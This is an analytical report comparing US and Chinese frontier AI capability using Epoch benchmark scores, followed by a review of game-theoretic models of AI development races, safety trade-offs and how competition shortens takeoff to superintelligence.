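The six companies from Moonshot to Meta, three of them American, are too close together for the index to rank them reliably. At that point, America's lead over China was the lead of two companies over everyone else. Google and Meta have since released much stronger models, so the order in the middle of the table is out of date.

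### The gap between the United States and China

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 has been American. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Through December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap came early, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. Asia Society's recent figure of two or three months is shorter than any gap in this series.

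The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores support this estimate. The Pro version, released on April 24, 2026, scored just below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch's one-point allowance would reduce the lag to six and a half months, while dividing by the trend would raise it to almost 11.

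Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released four days before DeepSeek V4, scored higher and lagged by about five months by strict matching. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of them failed. Epoch's data fit this description. Between late January and mid-July 2026, the company with the best Chinese score changed five times, among Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. An estimate for any one Chinese company is therefore likely to overstate how far behind the country is.

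Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 scored 5.2 points below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both methods give a lag of 4.4 months, close to the shortest that Epoch had recorded.

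By September 1 no Chinese model had scored higher than K3, so its lag by matching had grown to almost six months even though there was no new American record. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so estimates made just after a big Chinese launch tend to be the lowest. The American record rose to 174 in November. To stay five points behind, a Chinese developer would have needed a model that scored about 169, about 12 points above K3's September score. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

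### Why percentages shrink when months need not

Many news reports give the American lead over China as a percentage, and these figures have been falling. Stanford's AI Index put the lead at 2.7 percent on the voting site Arena in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

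A percentage gap between Arena ratings means very little. The top models are rated about 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points. At that difference, voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would fall from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

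A test with a maximum score of 100 can also make a steady lead look as if it is shrinking. Suppose a leader scores 50, 70, 85, 93 and 97 at half-year intervals, and a follower gets the same scores six months later. When the leader reaches 70, the follower is at 50, which is 29 percent lower. When the leader reaches 97, the follower is at 93, which is only 4 percent lower. The follower is still six months behind, but the scores are closer because the leader has little room left to improve on the test.

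The ECI, which has no maximum score, shows much less change than the percentages. The best American model was 8.6 points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2025 and 8.9 points ahead at the end of June 2026, the month of Bloomberg Intelligence's record low. The gap narrowed in July, when K3 came out.

### What the scores leave out

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was the first Chinese model to score higher on the ECI than OpenAI's o3. That was nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement, and OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it. Unreleased models matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gaps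 are larger than the published ones.

Developers can also tune their models to the tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a student specifically for the SAT. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their makers work harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

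Two biases could exaggerate that finding. Testers may run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve degraded versions. They also usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. The ECI also already includes some private tests, so doubling Epoch's estimates would overcorrect. Still, an open-weight lag of more than six months seems more likely to me than a lag of four months.

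The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The same comparison using Epoch's scores gives a gap of almost seven months.

A company can also lead overall but trail in the work that matters most to its customers. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee found it three points behind on software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. If recursive self-improvement decides the race, a lead in programming and AI research may matter more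 than an overall lead.

Gaps between countries are just as uneven. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, and Gul counts ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video generators. But in cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026.

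Even a clear lead on benchmarks may make little difference to someone who wants a job done. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked their work by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65 percent of the marks. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in the same way, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

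## Why would a competitor trade safety for speed?

When rivals are as close as Anthropic and OpenAI, a developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose its place to one that doesn't. Economists and philosophers have modeled this choice mathematically for more than a decade. The models are useful for working out which assumptions make carelessness advantageous, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is because most of their numbers are invented.

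### How a close follower makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish their AIs.

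A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *D*, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it holds back instead, the leader wins, and the follower gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The follower is indifferent when

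*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. If it took more precautions, the follower would do better by overtaking, and if it took fewer, it would run an extra risk for no benefit.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. It can't raise its safety to 0.6, because the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while holding back would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

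In the model, Amodei's claim that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead is true when *e* = 1, because then *s* = *D*. If the follower fears disaster more than defeat, the leader can spend more than its lead on safety. At *e* = 0.5, it can spend twice its lead.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so that the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

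| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger mainly because they narrow the gap between the best two. That gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If capabilities run from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

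More surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can make a competitor less careful. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting its precautions would change who wins, but it knows that doing so would make its own victory more dangerous. A leader that sees a follower close behind knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

Later models disagree about how the number of competitors affects the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger is greatest with two players, at least when they care much less about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe. In his model, the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone, and a stronger technology brings a better chance of winning. In the simplest version, a player facing one equal rival raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points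 if it makes its technology 1 percent stronger. Against four equal rivals, the same improvement adds only 0.16 points, so the player has less reason to take the risk.

A year later, Polborn co-authored a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It assumes that firms share a fixed pool of resources and that each divides its part between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, each puts a larger fraction of its part into speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) likewise finds, in a model fitted to forecasts of takeoff, that extra laboratories make each one race harder. These models better support the claim that one rival is more dangerous than none than the claim that ten are more dangerous than five.

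### How carelessness spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead assume that developers copy whoever is doing well. They simulated a population of 100 developers racing in pairs. Some always took precautions, some never did, and others began carefully and then matched their rival's choice from the previous round. Careless developers worked faster but risked a disaster that would wipe out their winnings.

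Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is close enough to outweigh anything earned on the way. Two developers split the prize equally if both are careful or both are careless, but two careless developers get it sooner, which makes it worth 1.5 times as much in the model. They also lose it all if there is a disaster, which has probability *p*. Both being careless is therefore better for them than both being careful only if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* must be below 33 percent.

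But carelessness still spreads at much higher risks than that. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, a total of 0.5. A careless developer gets 1.5 × (1 − *p*) against a careful rival and 0.75 × (1 − *p*) against another careless one, a total of 2.25 × (1 − *p*). The careless total is higher until *p* reaches 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, careless developers take over even though all the developers would be better off if they were all careful. Retaliation doesn't prevent this when the race is short, because a careless developer needs only a small head start to take the whole prize. With more developers in each race, carelessness spreads at even higher risks, because one careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

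Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the "innovation zone" and warn that regulation there could do harm. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff, and the model includes nobody outside the race. A one-in-four risk that is acceptable to the developers could still be terrible for everyone else.

### When safety pays for itself

In all of these models, safety reduces speed, but some safety work also makes a product better. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts wants one that follows instructions and doesn't delete the records. Suppose we change the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that a more useful product makes up for half the speed lost to precautions. The leader's safety is then 2*D*/*e* instead of *D*/*e*. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

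Customers can also punish carelessness. In simulations by Han and colleagues, buyers reject a product for a round if they find out that its maker ignored safety, and a careful rival gets the whole market. In the main example, the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and carelessness again makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful developer earns 1 a round, while a careless one earns 2.4, or nothing if buyers find out. Care is therefore more profitable when the chance of discovery is above 58 percent, even without any risk of disaster.

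This discipline is strong only while ordinary income matters. Han and colleagues set the final prize at 10,000, or 100 a round in a race of 100 rounds. A developer that expects to win that much will hardly worry about losing a market worth 4. When they extended the race to a million rounds, careful developers did much better. A company that sees AI as a long competition for customers therefore has a commercial reason to be careful, but that reason weakens as it comes to believe superintelligence is close.

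Customers also can't reward safety work that is hidden from them. They notice when a model leaks their data, but they can't tell how carefully a company guards a model it uses only for its own research. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, customers won't see much of the relevant safety work.

A few careful companies might still influence the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar simulation on networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. Carelessness became much rarer under almost all conditions, but it hardly changed on a grid where every developer had four neighbours. This gives weak support to Anthropic's argument that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, where others will copy them. The support is weak because the simulated populations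 had about a thousand members, while the real race has about a dozen.

### Racing at a loss

Rivalry can even draw firms into a race that they expect to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, who teaches at the public policy school UChicago Harris, told the school (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Extra resources bring AGI sooner in markets of either size. In a market with few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because each firm can use them to increase both speed and safety.

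This may explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A limit that applied to everyone would let each firm be more careful without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such a request needn't be public-spirited.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the conditions for racing at a loss the "suicide region". Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 10 and has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 300. A developer that goes first can expect

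0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 − 10 = −30.

If a competitor lets its rival go first, it faces a 0.3 chance of a disaster with a harm of 300, so it can expect −0.3 × 300 = −90. Going first is worth −30, so it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the harm doubled to 600, going first would be worth −120 and coming second −180, so going first would still be better by 60. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because both sides suffer it whoever deploys. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter anyone.

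A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, going first is worth an additional 0.1 × 300 = 30. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the harm a disaster would do. The developers most afraid of catastrophe could therefore hurry the most, if each believes it is more careful than its rivals. This objection can be raised against Anthropic's reason for competing.

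Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy whatever happens. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30. Waiting would also leave more time for safety research, which in Tan's model raises the chance of a safe result. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. The result is therefore a warning about rivals who can't be persuaded to wait, and it doesn't show that fear of catastrophe never restrains anyone.

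### What the loser gets

Tan's result also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. In the example above, suppose the follower gets a share *S* of the prize if the leader's AI is safe. Going first is then better by 70 × (1 − 2*S*) − 10, which stays positive until *S* reaches about 43 percent. The follower's share therefore has to be nearly half before it removes the reason to go first, at least against a rival that is certain to deploy.

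In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, much less generosity is enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to that model a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms value those causes as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away 60 percent lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.2. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster then falls from 60 percent to zero. If the firms value the causes less, and consider such a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the chance is 24 percent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with profits that large might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

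Several of the companies, including SpaceX and Moonshot, can make money without coming first, so their enmity in the competition for customers is probably well below 1. Enmity is much higher for anyone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. The same company may therefore accept quite different risks depending on whether it believes it is competing for customers or for that advantage.

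Even a bitter war need not push enmity to 1. Polborn recounts that when Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, heard in 1942 that an atomic bomb might make the oceans explode, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the odds of disaster were below about three in a million.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

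People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being reckless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. It might instead be a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each will keep to the plan if sure the other will.

A small example shows what separates the two games. Two equally capable developers can each be careful or fast. A fast developer always beats a careful one, but whenever the winner is fast there is a chance *p* of disaster. As before, a developer's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 0.5. These are one developer's expected payoffs:

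| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

If the risk is 10 percent, a developer does better by going fast whether its rival is fast or careful, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt at 40 percent, because a developer with a careful rival then does better by being careful too. The switch happens at *p* = *e*/2, which is 25 percent here. If enmity were 1, the risk would have to exceed 50 percent for care to be the better response to a careful rival.

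More elaborate models divide in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that when the risk is low, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, and when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant it, they see the race as a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does.

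A stag hunt can still end badly, because going fast remains the best reply to a fast rival. In Polborn's model, too, maximum recklessness by everyone is always a stable outcome. The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. In the example with a 40 percent risk, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. At a 30 percent risk it needs to be 78 percent sure, and at a 60 percent risk only 22 percent sure.

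Each developer also acts on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the risk at 10 percent will go fast whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 40 percent will then go fast too, because against a fast developer it gets 0.45 by going fast and only 0.30 by being careful, so one optimist is enough to start the race. Polborn similarly finds that the most reckless player alone determines how much restraint can last. Real developers do seem to estimate the risk differently, since Amodei has called for a slowdown and Zuckerberg has warned against delaying releases by even a month.

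### Hidden progress

Rivals find it harder to trust each other when they can't see each other's best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means keeping the leading AI level with safety research. In one example, two firms that start level with each other and with safety research each get 0.40 times their initial profit by pacing together and 0.345 by racing. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, just less than it would get by racing. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

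Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up gains ground during the delay before deployment, and keeps that ground even if its rival starts racing once it finds out. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. At intermediate risk they can if the delay is short enough, and at high enough risk they can however long it is. Real delays can last for months, as OpenAI's did with o3.

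This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't change it afterwards. A team that sees a close rival therefore has a reason to cut its precautions, and it can't respond to a rival's restraint with its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and adjusting, which is closer to what companies do when they release new models every few weeks. Their result is therefore the better guide for companies that can see what their rivals are doing and respond in time.

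But faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can't restart once they have stopped, and each would like the other to stop first. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting, so it has less reason to stop first. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop, although improving it further makes one possible again. When trust is low enough, neither firm ever stops and the race always ends in disaster.

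## How much sooner does competition bring superintelligence?

Competition has probably brought some models to market a few months early and pushed some companies to build data centres before they had enough customers to fill them. Ordinary demand explains much of the rest. The largest estimate of competition's effect comes from a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, in which competition shortens takeoff from almost six years to a year and a half. But that result depends heavily on how dangerous Gan assumes a fast takeoff to be.

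### Spending on chips and data centres

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A company whose sales grow that fast needs more data centres whether or not it has a rival, and this demand accounts for much of Anthropic's expansion.

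The effect of rivalry is easier to see where companies spend ahead of their revenue. OpenAI is expanding at a loss, and Meta is spending heavily although it sells little AI. Without competitors, Meta would still want chips for its advertising business, but it would have much less reason to build five enormous campuses at once.

Competition can also slow research. Todd notes that open-source rivals keep prices low. Customers then use more AI, so companies need more chips to serve them, but they make less profit on each sale to spend on the next model. A monopolist could charge more and put the extra money into research, though it could also rely on its lead and invest less.

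### Shorter gaps between releases

In Epoch AI's September data, 13 reasoning models set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A new record came every 65 days on average from September 2024 to October 2025, and every 41 days from then until June 2026. In both periods, each record typically beat the last by about two points. A straight line fits the whole series well. The second period looks faster than it was because GPT-5 Pro, the model that divides the two periods, was two points below the trend. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June record by September 1, 84 days later.

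Rivalry seems to affect when a company releases a model it has already built. OpenAI ended Google's first lead after 16 days by releasing o3, which it had announced months earlier, and the second after 23 days by releasing GPT-5.2 Pro. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model. The timing doesn't prove that one company was reacting to another, and because companies don't build frontier models from scratch in 16 days, Google's release at most got o3 out sooner. An earlier release gives customers a better model sooner, but it doesn't necessarily bring the next model any closer.

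### AI that does AI research

Automated research could matter much more, because it speeds up the development of every later model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' research-related capabilities for METR, an independent evaluator, using a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. It doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026).

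The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

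These tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work, while those of a year ago were clearly below it.

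OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to a September post of the same name, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000. OpenAI had warned in the September post that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

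The best evidence on overall progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's unreleased models and research data and found that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. If "most" means just over half, automation alone made progress a little over 1.5 times as fast. Outsiders can't properly check METR's findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

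As of August, however, Epoch AI's benchmarking of public models showed no recent speed-up, as the Washington think tank IFP points out. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score right at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend had projected for the next record. Anthropic uses its models internally before it sells them, so any acceleration would appear late in public scores. One high score isn't enough to confirm an acceleration, but METR's finding now looks more plausible than it did in August.

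A company without rivals would automate its research too. At $2,400 a day, the bill over 250 working days is $600,000 a year, a reasonable price for something that makes a frontier researcher much more productive. Rivalry probably affects how far and how fast companies automate more than whether they do it. OpenAI says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue, but it has set a date for an automated researcher, and a company that believed Zuckerberg's warning about falling behind would find it hard to wait.

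### What duplicated effort costs

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy means each company has to discover for itself what its rivals already know. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own within six months. They spent effort catching up with OpenAI instead of working on something new.

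Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much time labs lose by duplicating research. It assumes that a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast, so three equal labs that pooled their chips would go √3, or about 1.7, times as fast as each does alone. Allowing for growth in compute, they would finish an 18-month takeoff in 12.5 months. In practice they would save less time, because companies already learn from one another's products and hire one another's staff. Still, duplication means that competition could delay superintelligence if a merged company worked as hard as three rivals do, though Gan's model suggests that it wouldn't.

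### Gan's model of takeoff

In Gan's model, takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that offers these numbers "for the sake of example": three companies, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, which falls to about 40 percent if the government caps the risk each company may run. Gan adds further assumptions and fits the remaining values to match these numbers. The 18 months and the 75 percent are therefore inputs, and the model's results are its estimates of what would happen if the labs behaved differently.

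Each lab divides its compute among research on capability, research on safety, and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, safety gets 5 percent and customers get the remaining 45. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. More capable AI also makes research more productive, up to ten times by the end, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. If a lab gives *x* percent of its compute to capability research, takeoff lasts *T* months, where

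2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level.

The danger in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much the labs have learned about safety. In words, the hazard equation is

monthly hazard = (danger of having the model + danger of each advance × speed of progress) × fraction of the danger that safety knowledge leaves.

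A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Delay helps by giving the labs more time to learn before each advance, but it also adds months of living with AI that is already dangerous. Gan puts three quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability scale, which the labs cross in the last three months if they go at full speed.

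A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a total hazard of 0.12 over a year, or an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay would reduce the total.

The labs also compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. They share the other half equally, and a catastrophe destroys everything. An early lab might not win the prize, since customers may later switch to another model. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two others has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

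### The price of one more month

Suppose one of three level labs considers waiting another month. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent to it because of discounting (money now is worth more than money later), and another 2.5 percent because it is likelier to win the prize. But the lab bears only a third of the loss that its extra speed causes, since a catastrophe would hit all three. It therefore waits only if the value of a month is at least three times its own gain:

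3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent.

Gan rounds this "racing hurdle" to 8.3 percent and divides it into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that falls on the other two labs, and 7.5 for the contest. For *N* labs, the formula is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how sharply a month's head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value.

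Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because all the labs wait together, so none loses ground, and they collectively bear the whole loss from going faster. A month's delay that cut the total hazard by 0.02, or 2 percent, would easily clear that hurdle, but each racing lab would refuse it.

Gan infers the 7.5 percent from an assumption about compute, rather than from a measurement of how much companies want to win. The assumption is that racing labs put half their compute into research, and at that share the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and shared hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, so Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest. If the labs were also hurrying because their founders were ambitious or didn't believe in the danger, the 7.5 percent would include those effects too.

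### How much time competition takes away

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

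In this scenario, three racing labs reach the end of takeoff 51 months sooner than they would under a common rule. At first, the rule nearly bans capability research. But compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so 0.06 percent of the final amount is more than a lab's entire compute at the start. It is doubtful that anyone would keep buying chips at that rate while research moved so slowly.

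American companies following a common rule might not be able to delay for 69 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped. With the delay capped at 12 months, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's best common rule is 47 percent, well below 75 percent but far above 6 percent.

Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and the common rule to the contest, though the share depends on which of two forces one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the two forces multiply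 each other. A lab that bears a third of the loss weighs its chance of winning the prize three times as heavily.

The order of removal matters less for speed. In this scenario, the contest for the prize explains most of the lost time either way. By Gan's formula, counting all the hazard lengthens takeoff to about 37 months. The contest then accounts for 37 of the 51 lost months if one removes it first and 32 if one removes it second.

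The effect of extra labs is less certain. Gan's main version holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, so each lab contributes less when there are more labs. The hurdle then rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 10.6 percent with four. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. A fourth lab then makes the others slightly slower, but total risk still rises because one more lab is adding hazard.

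When four labs compete, the model's research share jumps to 95 percent and customers get no compute. The labs lose nothing by this because the model ignores what customers pay during takeoff. Real companies need that money to buy chips, so they would probably put less of their compute into research.

### If one lab holds back, or all of them publish

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent and the other two choose their best response. They reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, because each now has only one serious rival for the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall comes from removing the risk from the first lab's own research, which would lower the chance to 61 percent even if the others didn't slow down. The other two still finish takeoff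 in about 20 months, so the first lab's restraint delays superintelligence by only two months.

A smaller sacrifice is about as effective in proportion. If the careful lab keeps 10 percent of its compute for research, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if every lab does the same.

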